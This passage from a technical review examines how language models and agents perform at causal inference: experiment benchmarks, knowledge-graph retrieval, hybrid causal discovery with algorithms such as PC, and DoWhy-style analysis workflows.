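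Once an agent had tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95 percent of the time. Most failures happened before an agent had tried one. The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a relevant control, but then often missed the right dose or failed to combine it with a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to isolate a relevant control at all, or tested one only in the direction that the misleading correlations in the data suggested.

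No model reliably repaired systems with two independent causes. GPT-6 Astra fixed 6 percent of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol fixed none. Systems in which a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another were just as hard, partly because they also had a second cause. In a larger test, Claude Opus 5.5 found exactly the right policy for the subgroups three times, but each time it left out the fix for the other cause.

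Agents did much better in a second test, ACED-Query, where the task specifies the causal question or decision and the agent only has to collect and interpret the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 90 percent on the main tasks, although it almost never repaired a system in the first test. GPT-6 Astra led on repairs but scored surprisingly low here, between 41 and 77 percent depending on how the researchers set up the agent. The limit of four turns may have hurt it, since unfinished and badly formatted answers count as wrong.

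Several other tests let agents intervene. Leban and colleagues describe CausalGame, which grades the causal claims in agents' reports on simulated game worlds, and CausaLab, in which agents must work out a simulated laboratory system with a limited number of interventions. Chen and colleagues cite work by Rushil Gupta and colleagues in which agents chose gene and molecule experiments. Shuffling the feedback made little difference to the agents, which suggests they were not learning much from their results.

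A simple program found a working fix for about 51 percent of the systems, compared with 53 percent for the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, and 13 percent for choosing controls at random. The program measured each system once, ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, and then tested them in experiments. Correlations can therefore be a good guide to which controls to test first, even though they are a poor basis for recommending a fix.

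The program had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. The agents saw only their latest result and their own notes, though they could run code on the stored data. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, its share of acceptable answers rose from 41 to 56 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve, so poor note-taking explains only some of the failures.

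## Supplying causal facts from knowledge graphs

A language model that cannot run an experiment can still use a *knowledge graph* to look up what others have found. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as two entities and the relation between them, such as "smoking causes lung cancer." Developers hope that a model with the relevant facts in its prompt will invent fewer causal links, fill in the steps between a cause and a distant effect, and cite sources for its claims.

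### From a question to a path

Suppose someone asks whether the drug raloxifene can cause melanoma. Susanti and Färber (2025), in *Paths to Causality*, use this example to introduce a system that works in five steps:

1. Find the entries for raloxifene and melanoma in a knowledge graph. Here the graph is Hetionet, which combines 29 biomedical databases.
2. Retrieve the paths that connect them. There are 32 short ones, and 1,031 if the search goes one step further.
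3. Rank the paths and keep the best, since a thousand would swamp the prompt.
4. Write the chosen path out as text: raloxifene raises the activity of the gene ERBB2, which has an association with melanoma.
5. Give the language model this text, the two names and a sentence that mentions both, and ask whether the relation is causal.

The path suggests how the drug might cause melanoma, but its second link is only an association. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of ways to add information to prompts, lists such links among the main weaknesses of graph retrieval, along with mistakes about which names refer to the same thing.

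Choosing a path is also difficult. Susanti and Färber train their ranking program on paths that they label relevant whenever Mistral 7B, a small language model, answers correctly with that path in the prompt. In one example, the correct answer is that the epilepsy drug carbamazepine can cause lupus. A path labelled relevant runs from carbamazepine to conjunctivitis, then to the leukaemia drug dasatinib, then to a lupus rash. According to Hetionet, both drugs cause conjunctivitis and dasatinib causes the rash. Conjunctivitis is therefore a collider, and the path gives no reason to think that carbamazepine causes lupus. A path of the same form through kidney failure was labelled irrelevant because Mistral answered wrongly with it. A path can therefore lead a model to the right answer without being evidence for it, and a user who treats it as evidence will be misled.

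### How much retrieval helps

Susanti and Färber tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs that human experts had labelled. They highlight a gain on genes and diseases, where Llama 3 8B's F1 score rose from 33.3 without a path to 77.8 with one. This test was small, and the published scores imply that with a path Llama found 14 of 17 causal pairs instead of 4, while its false alarms rose from 3 to 5.

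They write that paths helped in every experiment, but their results include exceptions. On pairs of genes, Llama scored 53.3 without a path, and five of the seven methods of choosing a path lowered its score. On drugs and side effects, no model raised a false alarm under any method, so the test probably contained only causal pairs. A model that always answered "causal" would then score 100, and the gains on this test may show only that a path makes models more likely to give that answer. The sentence in the prompt can also give the answer away, as in "FGF6 contributes to the growth of prostate cancer".

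The graph's contribution is easier to isolate in an earlier study, *Knowledge Graph Structure as Prompt*. Susanti and Färber (2024) trained models with 125 to 560 million parameters on 16 examples and reported a gain of up to 15.1 points from a comparison in which both the training method and the use of the graph differed. With the same training method, that gain falls to 1.3 points. Across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the best use of the graph changed the score by between −0.2 and +5.5 points.

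Models that small have little knowledge of their own, so a graph might help larger ones less. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, tested a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on two causal graphs that experts had drawn about how children with cerebral palsy walk. One covers the energy that walking takes, and the other gait after surgery. The model judged every pair of variables from their names and descriptions, with or without retrieving text from more than 2,500 research papers, excluding the two that contain the correct graphs. Two of the retrieval methods, HippoRAG 2 and LightRAG, organise the papers as a knowledge graph, while another, RAPTOR, retrieves passages and summaries of them. The numbers of arrows below were calculated from the published precision and recall.

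| | Walking energy: F1 | Correct arrows (of 30) | False arrows | Gait after surgery: F1 | Correct arrows (of 16) | False arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.55 | 17 | 15 | 0.71 | 15 | 11 |
| Plain passages | 0.62 | 16 | 6 | 0.48 | 8 | 9 |
| RAPTOR | 0.83 | 29 | 11 | 0.62 | 13 | 13 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.79 | 25 | 8 | 0.61 | 11 | 9 |
| LightRAG | 0.79 | 28 | 13 | 0.63 | 13 | 12 |

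Retrieval greatly improved the results on the first graph but worsened them on the second, where the model had already found 15 of the 16 arrows without it. Organising the papers as a knowledge graph worked clearly better than using plain passages, but summaries worked about as well as the knowledge graph. Every method added false arrows. Batool and colleagues did not trace where these errors came from, but they point out that a relevant paper may describe an association or an indirect effect, neither of which justifies a direct arrow. Retrieving more passages did not reliably improve the results.

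Other systems use causal links to answer open questions about documents, a form of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). *CausalRAG* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) turns uploaded papers into a graph, starts from the entries closest to the question and follows their links outward. A language model then picks out the causal paths and summarises them for the final answer. With GPT-4o mini, the answers scored 78.0 out of 100 for faithfulness, compared with 67.4 for HippoRAG 2. Faithfulness means agreement with the documents, so an answer that repeats a paper's confounded result can get full marks. *CausalRAG* gives diapers and beer as an example of a causal connection, but the pair is better known as an example of a correlation in shopping data.

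Most of the successor system's improvement came from finding and organising the right text, rather than from causal links. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRAG2*, tested GPT-5 nano on questions about medical papers and measured how far its wording overlapped with reference answers. It scored 12.6 without retrieval, 26.9 with ordinary text retrieval and 36.5 with CausalRAG2. With LeanRAG, which groups related facts without looking for causes, it scored 34.3. The paper uses "causal" to mean logical dependencies and sequences of events described in the text, not causes inferred from data.

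The case for retrieval is stronger when the aim is to let people check an answer. *Structure Over Scale* (Saouda, Bale and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for medical questions in which each causal link points to the passages that support it. The answering model receives those passages instead of the links. The system's graphs have 333 to 1,583 variables, while rival graphs have roughly 5,000 entries, so a specialist could read and correct the smaller ones. Selecting passages with the graph scored 6 percentage points higher than selecting them by similarity alone, and the answers were about as accurate as those from the larger graphs.

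### How claims get into a graph

A reader can trace a link in a knowledge graph back to its source, but the source's claim may be false. CauseNet, a large causal graph, contains 11.6 million relations that its makers extracted from web pages, using patterns built around words such as "cause" and "due to". *Causal Question Answering with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a manual check of a version with 197,806 relations found a precision of 96 percent. This precision measures how often the pages made the extracted claims, not how often those claims are true.

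*Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (Hagen, Allein and Potthast, 2026) points out that the knowledge graph CauseNet includes the claims that vaccines cause autism and that sugar makes people hyperactive. Scientists have tested both claims and found no support for either. But the makers of such graphs typically filter out sentences that deny a causal link, so the graphs include false claims without the rebuttals.

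Some older graphs are cruder. *Guided Generation of Cause and Effect* (2021) describes a method that pairs individual words on either side of a causal phrase. From a sentence about a storm causing a tremendous amount of damage on some beaches, it extracts "storm, damage" but also "storm, tremendous" and "storm, beach". Giving more weight to pairs that recur reduces this noise but also favours common errors. *CDF-RAG* (2025) has GPT-4 check each extracted pair before storing it. This can catch nonsensical pairs, but GPT-4 may repeat misconceptions from the web pages it was trained on.

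Hagen and colleagues built a graph that includes claims denying a causal link as well as claims asserting one. They used a series of small language models to extract 198,641 claims from 807,335 post titles on Reddit's science forum, and 4.3 percent of those claims deny a link. The graph records which title each claim came from. For 143 pairs of events, it contains both a claim that one causes the other and a claim that it does not.

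Extraction still makes errors that matter for causal questions. On test sentences, the F1 score was 85 to 87 percent for spotting causal content and 89 to 97 percent for classifying the relation between two given events, but only 70 to 73 percent for marking where the description of each event starts and ends. The system also extracted the claim that a slow earthquake causes movement deep in the crust from a title that said the earthquake indicates such movement. Dropping a few words can also make a claim dangerous. Eating peanuts in infancy may prevent peanut allergy, but without "in infancy" the claim is dangerous advice for anyone who already has the allergy.

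Such a graph also differs from the causal graphs discussed so far. It can contain loops and contradictions, and a link may stand for a long chain of causes or hold only under conditions the writer left out. Hagen and colleagues therefore treat the claims as candidates and warn that using them as arrows in a causal graph requires further evidence and assumptions.

### A correct fact and a misleading dataset

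Even an error-free graph leaves the hardest part of a causal analysis undone. In an invented example, the graph correctly shows that a drug treats a disease. A hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the disease, and its doctors gave the drug mostly to the sickest.

| | Died with drug | Died without drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | −10 points |
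| Mild cases | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | −5 points |
| Everyone | 125 of 500 (25%) | 80 of 500 (16%) | +9 points |

Severity is a confounder, and we assume it is the only one. Half of the patients are severe cases, so the average treatment effect on deaths is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−5) = −7.5 points. The drug saves lives, although treated patients died more often.

Suppose that a model compares the two groups without adjusting for severity and finds the 9-point difference. The retrieved fact is a reason to doubt that the drug is killing people, but the comparison is still confounded by severity. The fact also doesn't show how large the drug's effect is. "Treats" is compatible with 20 fewer deaths per hundred patients, 1 fewer, or no difference, because some drugs relieve symptoms without prolonging life.

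If the model answers that these records show the drug preventing deaths, it is still hallucinating, even though it has the direction of the effect right. It would give the same answer for records from a hospital that used a harmful dose. The agents that judged alcohol and vaccines by name made this kind of mistake with facts from memory, and a graph could make the mistake worse by adding a citation.

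| Error in an answer about the drug | Can retrieval correct it? |
|---|---|
| Denying that the drug treats the disease | Yes, if the graph contains the fact |
| Inventing or skipping a step in how the drug works | Yes, if the graph contains the steps and the system picks the right path |
| Giving no source | Yes, if each link keeps its source |
| Taking +9 points for the drug's effect | No, though the fact may prompt a second look |
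| Failing to adjust for severity | Sometimes, if the graph links severity with both treatment and death |
| Giving the wrong size or too narrow an interval | No |

Defenders of knowledge graphs can reply that the row on severity matters most. A model could search the graph for anything that affects both who gets the drug and who dies. If it finds severity, and the hospital recorded it, adjusting for severity in the hospital's data gives −7.5 points. If the hospital did not record severity, the model can at least name it as the reason for declining to answer.

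Searching a knowledge graph for confounders is a good use of it, but the search has to account for the direction of the arrows. In their 2024 study, Susanti and Färber give models the neighbours that two entries share in the graph. The gene ERBB2 and breast cancer share 95 in Hetionet. A shared neighbour can be a confounder, a mediator or a collider, so adjusting for all 95 would be a mistake. The graph may also lack the relevant link. A medical graph probably records that severe illness causes death, but it is unlikely to record the prescribing habits of one hospital. Finding no confounder in the graph is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

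The cerebral palsy studies show one way to divide the work. Experts drew the causal graphs and tested the independences they implied against patient data, and a separate statistical model then estimated the effects. A language model with RAPTOR could have given those experts a useful draft of the walking-energy graph, with 29 of its 30 arrows. The experts would still have had to find the draft's 11 false arrows, any of which could make a mediator look like a confounder.

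## Combining language models with causal discovery algorithms

Patient data could help those experts check the draft. A causal discovery algorithm such as PC could remove some of the false arrows. But it often can't determine the direction of the remaining arrows, and language models tend to be good at that. Ban, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *From Query Tools to Causal Architects*, were among the first to feed a model's causal statements into an algorithm that learns from data, and many others have followed.

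### One answer, two arrows

Suppose a clinic records pain (A), poor sleep (C) and low mood (B). All three correlate, but pain and low mood are unrelated among patients who sleep equally badly. The algorithm therefore draws A – C – B and rules out a collider at C (A → C ← B). Three graphs remain: A → C → B, A ← C ← B and A ← C → B.

If a language model's answer is that pain causes poor sleep, that answer also orients the line between sleep and mood. The line must point from sleep to mood, because an arrow from mood to sleep would make sleep a collider, which the data have already ruled out.

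If low mood actually causes poor sleep, which in turn causes pain, both arrows are wrong. The clinic would treat pain to improve patients' mood, which wouldn't work, and would never learn that treating low mood relieves pain. More data of the same kind would not expose the mistake, because all three graphs imply the same independences.

### Ways to use the answer

The simplest option is a *hard constraint*, which forces an arrow into the graph or forbids it, whatever the data look like.

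A *prior* is more flexible. Many algorithms give each candidate graph G a score and search for the highest. With a prior, the score is

log P(data | G) + log P(G)

The first term measures how well the graph fits the data, and the second measures how plausible the graph was before seeing the data. Suppose the language model gives a 90 percent probability to pain causing poor sleep and 10 percent to the reverse. The graph A → C → B then gains log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2 points over the other two. All three fit the data equally well, so those 2.2 points determine the direction, however many patients the clinic has.

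Suppose the model also assigns a 90 percent probability to low mood causing poor sleep. The graph with the highest prior then has a collider at sleep, which implies that pain and mood are unrelated, and the prior puts this graph 2.2 points ahead of its nearest rivals. If pain and mood have a correlation of 0.14, and the measurements are roughly normally distributed, the graph loses about 0.01 points of fit per patient. It still ranks first with 100 patients, after losing about 1 point, but falls well behind with 1,000, after losing about 10.

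| Use of the model's answer | What the model supplies | Can more data correct a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Arrows to force or forbid | No |
| Prior in the score | A probability for each arrow | Only if the answer implies the wrong independences |
| Ordering | Which variables come earlier | No, but the data still determine which arrows exist |
| Check on the output | A verdict on lines that the algorithm left open | Usually not, but the model has fewer chances to be wrong |

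Two recent methods show how the last option works. In *CauTion* (2026), several algorithms vote on each line, and the language model is consulted only when the vote is close. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* asks the model about each disputed arrow several times and gives uncertain answers less weight. This limits the effect of guessing, but not of a misconception that the model repeats every time.

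### Models as imperfect experts

If the model will sometimes be wrong, an analyst can decide in advance how much risk to accept. Long, Piché and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts*, start from the Markov equivalence class and treat every graph in it as equally likely. They assume that each answer has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If that chance is 10 percent, and the model says that pain causes poor sleep and poor sleep causes low mood, the probabilities become:

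| Graph | Chance of getting these two answers | Probability of the graph |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 89% |
| A ← C → B | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 10% |
| A ← C ← B | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1% |

An analyst who accepts a 5 percent risk of excluding the true graph can adopt C → B, which is 99 percent likely, but has to leave the direction of the line between A and C undecided.

Long and colleagues tested this on four standard networks, Asia, CHILD, Insurance and ALARM. They started from the correct equivalence class, as if an algorithm had worked perfectly. They measured error by the *structural Hamming distance* (SHD), the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. With simulated experts that made independent errors, the method kept the true graph as often as it was designed to. With two versions of GPT-3.5, the SHD generally fell, but the newer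 version was overconfident, and the method accepted wrong arrows even at a low tolerance for risk.

*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) criticises the assumption that experts' errors are independent, because they are usually systematic. A language model trained on many accounts of pain ruining sleep and lost sleep ruining mood may base its answers about both links on that same story. If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong could then be close to 10 percent, rather than the 1 percent expected if the errors were independent.

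### Asking for an order instead of arrows

Models also confuse direct and indirect causes. Smoking damages the lungs, and the damage leads to respiratory disease. The correct answer to "Does smoking cause respiratory disease?" is yes, but a direct arrow between the two would be wrong if lung damage is in the graph. In *Bridging Causal Discovery and Large Language Models*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe this as a basic obstacle to building graphs from questions about pairs of variables. In *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, Kitson and Constantinou (2026) found that 31 percent of the false arrows from three small models were indirect effects and 30 percent joined variables with a common cause. Only 7 percent were true arrows with the direction reversed.

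In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) ask the language model only which variables come before which in the causal order. They prove that asking an all-knowing expert about pairs of variables always yields a correct order but not always a correct causal graph.

A correct order is enough to choose an adjustment set if the dataset has no hidden confounders, because adjusting for everything that precedes the treatment is then valid. This holds even in the check-up example, where adjusting for a variable that came before the treatment created a spurious association. The choice of clinic and exercise also came before the treatment, and adjusting for them as well blocks the path, but the rule fails if the dataset leaves them out.

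Real models don't answer simple questions about pairs of variables consistently enough to rely on. On Child, a medical network with 20 variables and 25 arrows, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers formed more than 3,000 loops, so they implied no order. Vashishtha and colleagues instead asked about three variables at a time, told the model to avoid loops, and took a majority vote for each pair, with GPT-4 breaking ties. The loops disappeared, and the resulting order reversed only one true arrow. The graph was much less accurate than the order, with an SHD of 28, which is worse than the 25 that a graph with no arrows would get.

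They then gave the order to PC and to CaMML, an algorithm that scores graphs. On seven networks, with 250 or 10,000 rows of data, the order reduced the number of backward arrows in 20 of 28 comparisons, made no difference in six and increased it in two, both using CaMML with 250 rows.

### Letting the model see the algorithm's result

Takayama, Okuda and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Models in Causal Discovery*, returned to hard constraints. They asked GPT-4 about every possible arrow and measured the probability that it would answer "yes". If the probability was 95 percent or more, most of their algorithms had to include the arrow, and if it was below 5 percent, the algorithm had to leave it out. In some versions, they first showed GPT-4 what the algorithm had found without help. The table shows the SHD for PC and for DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that uses the shape of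 the random noise to find directions.

| SHD (lower is better) | Algorithm alone | With GPT-4's knowledge | GPT-4 also sees the first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, 5 variables: PC | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Cars: DirectLiNGAM | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Weather, 6 variables: PC | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Weather: DirectLiNGAM | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Proteins, 11 variables: PC | 24 | 15 | 25 |
| Proteins: DirectLiNGAM | 29 | 17 | 15 |

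GPT-4's knowledge helped every time, but on the protein data the improvement came from removing false arrows. The PC algorithm missed 58 percent of the true arrows with that knowledge, compared with 47 percent without it. Showing GPT-4 the algorithm's first result sometimes cancelled the gain.

A test on unpublished health-screening data suggests why. Takayama and colleagues chose a sample for its misleading patterns, and the DirectLiNGAM algorithm concluded from it that HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, affects a person's age. GPT-4 rejected that conclusion whichever statistics it was given. But its confidence that age affects HbA1c, which is correct, fell from 99 percent to 17 percent when it was told that the algorithm had not found this effect. When it was also given the estimated strength of each effect, its confidence was below 5 percent, low enough to exclude a true effect from the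 causal graph. Even without statistics, it put the probability that age affects diastolic blood pressure at 0.1 percent, although age does affect it.

Kitson and Constantinou avoid this problem by keeping the two sources separate until the end. They ran three algorithms on simulated data from 26 published networks, separately asked three inexpensive language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, to propose causal arrows with probabilities, and then averaged the results. For example, if the algorithms always connect A and C but split evenly on the direction, and the models give 60 percent to A → C and 40 percent to no arrow, the averages are 55 percent for A → C, 25 percent for C → A and 20 percent for no arrow.

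| Average over 26 networks | Algorithms | Language models | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True arrows detected, in either direction | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| Detected arrows pointing the right way | 77% | 96% | not stated |
| F1 for the whole graph | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

The combination beat the better of its two sources on 22 of the 26 networks, by 0.056 on average. The 96 percent is somewhat inflated because it covers only the arrows that the models detected, which are probably the easiest for them. But the combination corrected 210 of the 312 arrows that the algorithms had pointed the wrong way or left unclear. The data were clean and had no hidden causes, so the algorithms would probably do worse on real data.

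### The case for a non-deciding role

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reject all these methods in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*. They argue that a language model should not influence whether an arrow exists or which way it points, not even through a prior.

They first point out that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, while a causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes. If a sentence says that rain makes the ground wet and so people walk carefully, the language model uses the rain to predict the careful walking, even though the rain adds no information once we know the ground is wet. This difference shows that training doesn't guarantee correct causal answers, but not that the answers are wrong. A model that predicts words in order can still report correctly that altitude affects temperature.

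Their argument about guarantees is much stronger. If its assumptions hold and it has enough data, PC finds the right equivalence class. A language model's answers have no such guarantee, and in a new field nobody knows how often they are wrong. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 14 standard networks and found that the scoring function rejected few of its wrong suggestions, although defenders of priors say the data will filter them out. Carefully edited prompts led to fewer errors, but only because GPT-4 made fewer wrong suggestions. Such prompts can also contain the answer, which may have inflated published results.

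The sleep example suggests that the filtering is poor partly because some wrong arrows leave the independences unchanged, so no amount of data can rule them out.

Adding a prior to the score applies Bayes' rule in logarithms, provided that the score approximates the log-likelihood and the prior contains real probabilities. Wu and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that it "lacks mathematical correctness". But they are right that some methods invent the scale of the prior, which can give the prior far too much or too little influence. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) limits the strength of its prior so that the data can still overturn a suggested arrow, and tests the effect of deliberately corrupting the prior.

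They would allow the language model only to suggest graphs for the algorithm to try, and would use a standard score to choose among them. On ten networks, GPT-4's suggestions led to better graphs than the usual random changes, while those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 did about as well as random changes. But the model decides more in this role than they admit. Their method lets it remove unlikely pairs before the search begins and propose which arrow to drop when a loop appears. The usual scores are also the same for every graph in an equivalence class, so if the model suggests A → C → B first, the score provides no reason to switch to A ← C ← B.

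In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue for stricter limits. They want agents to inspect data, explain methods and help interpret the results, but not to supply arrows, priors or constraints. They worry mainly that readers of a finished graph could not otherwise tell whether an arrow reflected the dataset, a common belief or the wording of a prompt. Their platform, causal-learn+, therefore requires the user to approve any outside knowledge. They demonstrate it on a personality questionnaire but do not compare its accuracy with that of a hybrid method.

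The best reply is that an analyst who refuses the model's help must leave the missing directions open, run an experiment, or ask human experts, who also make mistakes. The rule that Zheng and colleagues propose allows a compromise, in which a user may adopt the model's suggestion as an explicit assumption. The clinic could report A – C – B as its finding and add that, if pain causes poor sleep, poor sleep causes low mood. Readers who doubt that pain causes poor sleep would still have the finding.

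### Graphs published after training

Most of the gains reported above were measured on well-known networks, and Srivastava and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recite several of the small ones. A hybrid that takes its arrows from a memorised network would score very well on that network but be useless on a new problem.

Kitson and Constantinou tried to prevent this by renaming the variables, so that "asia" became "endemic_travel". They found no sign that the more recognisable networks gained more. But Claude Opus 4.6 was given the true graph when it wrote the new names and descriptions, so some hints may have remained. The health-screening test by Takayama and colleagues used data that GPT-4 had never seen, but some of the causal facts involved are common knowledge, such as that blood sugar doesn't affect age.

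Srivastava and colleagues collected four recent expert graphs, which are a better test. In their hybrid method, a language model first draws a graph from the variable names. PC then has to keep every line in that graph, even where the data suggest independence, and uses the model's directions before working out the rest. The table shows F1 scores for one version of PC on non-linear data, much of it simulated from the experts' graphs.

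| F1 | PC alone | Language model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory (11 variables) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's (11 variables) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays in Sweden (11 variables) | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications (63 variables) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The models did much worse here than on the famous networks, but combining them with data still helped. On the respiratory graph, the published shares imply that PC alone found 1 of the 20 true arrows, the model found 9, and the combination found 16. At least six correct arrows therefore appeared in neither source. This was probably the chain reaction from the sleep example, but with a helpful result, as correct answers from the model forced other lines to point the right way. The combination also produced more false arrows than the model alone, and precision fell from 0.90 to 0.64.

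The arrows that the model left out were less useful as a guide than the ones it proposed. When Srivastava and colleagues also forbade some of the omitted arrows, the scores fell. By contrast, a list of impossible arrows from the Swedish experts raised the bus-delay score from 0.67 to 0.70.

No method worked on the graph with 63 variables, where even the combination had an F1 of 0.07. The smaller graphs are also becoming less useful as tests, because they have been public for years and newer models may have been trained on them. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, both released after the graphs, scored about as well as earlier models, and the combination still beat each of its parts. Srivastava and colleagues recommend building new tests each year from the latest research papers.

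## Handing the analysis to causal inference software

Once an analyst has chosen a causal graph, the rest of the analysis follows rules that ordinary software can apply. A language model can turn a question such as "Does this drug work?" into a formal specification that names the treatment, the outcome, the estimand and the graph. A program then determines whether the effect is identifiable, computes it and runs diagnostic checks, so the model doesn't have to do the derivations or arithmetic. But the model still has to produce the specification, and GPT-5.3 got some part of it wrong on 62 percent of the questions in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*.

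### The drug table in DoWhy

A widely used program of this kind is DoWhy, an open-source Python library that Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021), in *DoWhy*, divide into four steps. For the 800 patients in the age version of the drug table, the steps are:

1. Model. The user, or a language model acting for the user, enters a graph with arrows from age to the drug, from age to recovery and from the drug to recovery.
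2. Identify. DoWhy finds the back-door path through age and returns the formula that adjusts for age.
3. Estimate. It applies the formula to the data and gets the −5 points from before, with a confidence interval that includes zero.
4. Refute. It repeats the analysis on altered data. With random numbers in place of the drug column, the effect should be close to zero. With a column of random numbers added as an extra confounder, it should stay at about −5. With a random fifth of the patients left out, it should move by only a couple of points.

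The second step also helps a model decline to answer when it should. If the graph includes age but the hospital did not record it, no formula works, and a model that reports this has the right reason for declining.

In the blood-pressure version, the randomised trial, the correct effect is +20 points. Blood pressure is a confounder in many medical datasets, so a model could easily enter it as one here. If it does, DoWhy receives the same numbers and arrows as before, with "age" replaced by "blood pressure". It returns the same estimate of −5 points, with the same interval and the same results on every check. That estimate is 25 points too low, and nothing in the output indicates the error.

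Sharma and colleagues simulated the mistake of adjusting for a mediator. In their data, a coin toss decides the treatment, which affects the outcome only through the mediator. Adjusting for the mediator gives a precise estimate of zero, but the true effect is 10 according to their text, or 9 according to the equations in their appendix.

Some wrong graphs are easier to catch. If a model leaves out the arrow from age to the drug, the graph implies that young and old patients were equally likely to take it, but the table shows that 75 percent of the young patients took it and only 25 percent of the old ones did. The data can't reveal the mistake in the trial's graph, though, because the right graph and the wrong one belong to the same Markov equivalence class.

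### What the checks can catch

A placebo test, which replaces the treatment with random numbers, can miss confounding, although Sharma and colleagues write that it can detect an error in any part of the analysis, including identification. Suppose nobody recorded age, and an analyst compares the pooled groups and gets +20. Random numbers have no connection with age, so putting them in the drug column removes the confounding along with the effect. The placebo estimate is about zero, and the analysis passes. Replacing the outcome with random numbers has the same weakness.

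Placebo tests catch programming errors and methods that find effects in noise, and dropping rows shows whether an estimate depends on a few unusual cases. *A Beginner's Guide to Causal Inference with DoWhy* runs such tests on simulated data with a true effect of 1.0. The placebo estimate is −0.00003, and the main estimate stays within 0.01 of the true effect after the tutorial adds a fake confounder or drops a fifth of the rows. The tutorial rightly notes that passing these tests cannot establish identification.

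*Sensitivity analysis* is more useful against hidden confounders. It asks how strong a confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. DoWhy can simulate one of a chosen strength, or measure its strength by how much variation it explains, according to PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_refuters package*, the library's documentation. A simpler measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

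E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the pooled drug table, recovery is 67.5 ÷ 47.5 = 1.42 times as likely with the drug, so the E-value is 1.42 + √(1.42 × 0.42) ≈ 2.19. A confounder that changed both the chance of treatment and the chance of recovery by a factor of 2.19 could produce the whole association. Age is a stronger confounder than that, because young patients are three times as common in the drug group as in the other group and recover at least 2.4 times as often as old patients. A doctor who saw the E-value and knew how much age matters would distrust the apparent 20-point increase in recovery.

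Language models can do this calculation. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four models the results of four medical studies but not the formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced all 11 published E-values, and DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. Interpreting the values was harder. DeepSeek always concluded that hidden confounding could "possibly" explain the result, whether the E-value was 1.3 or 4.25. The other three distinguished between strong and weak results and were sometimes more cautious than the original researchers. For example, the researchers in a lung disease study considered such confounding implausible for all three of their smoking measures, but every model answered "possibly" for the two with the lower E-values.

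An E-value wouldn't have helped with the trial, because it concerns a variable missing from the adjustment set and the mistake in the trial was including a variable that didn't belong.

### A workflow at Netflix

In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026) describe oci-agent, which Netflix uses for more than 100 analyses a month. A person writes a plan that names the treatment, the outcome and the confounders. An agent fills in a prepared notebook that calls tested statistical libraries, and a second agent, the "critic", reviews the results. The notebook combines a model of who gets the treatment with a model of the outcome. If the plan includes every confounder, the estimate is right in large samples as long as either model is correct.

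The notebook also checks whether the treated and untreated groups are similar enough to compare. It can drop people who were almost certain to get the treatment or almost certain not to. If it does, the critic must report that the estimate covers only the remaining people.

Netflix studied whether a new type of entertainment kept members subscribed. Given only the plan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran an ordinary regression and wrote a polished report. With oci-agent, the same model produced an estimate a quarter as large. Early users differed greatly from everyone else, and most members had almost no chance of being among them. The smaller estimate is probably closer to the truth, but there was no experiment to confirm it, and it applies to a narrower group of members.

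Chou and colleagues tested the system on simulated data with known answers from a 2016 competition at the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC). They used three datasets from each of the competition's 77 simulation designs, 231 in all. For the effect on the treated, the notebook's errors were small compared with those of the 44 methods in the competition, and its 95 percent intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. The intervals from the agents in *CausalDS* contained the true value only 39 percent of the time, though many of their datasets were much noisier. But the notebook's results mostly show that it uses good statistical methods, since the language model had few decisions to make.

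The critic then graded the estimates of the average effect over everyone, which is harder to determine in these data. It judged 192 satisfactory and 39 unsatisfactory, and the satisfactory ones had clearly smaller errors and more accurate intervals. But the critic based its grades on the notebook's diagnostics. Chou and colleagues do not compare it with a program that applies fixed thresholds to those diagnostics, so it is unclear how much the language model added.

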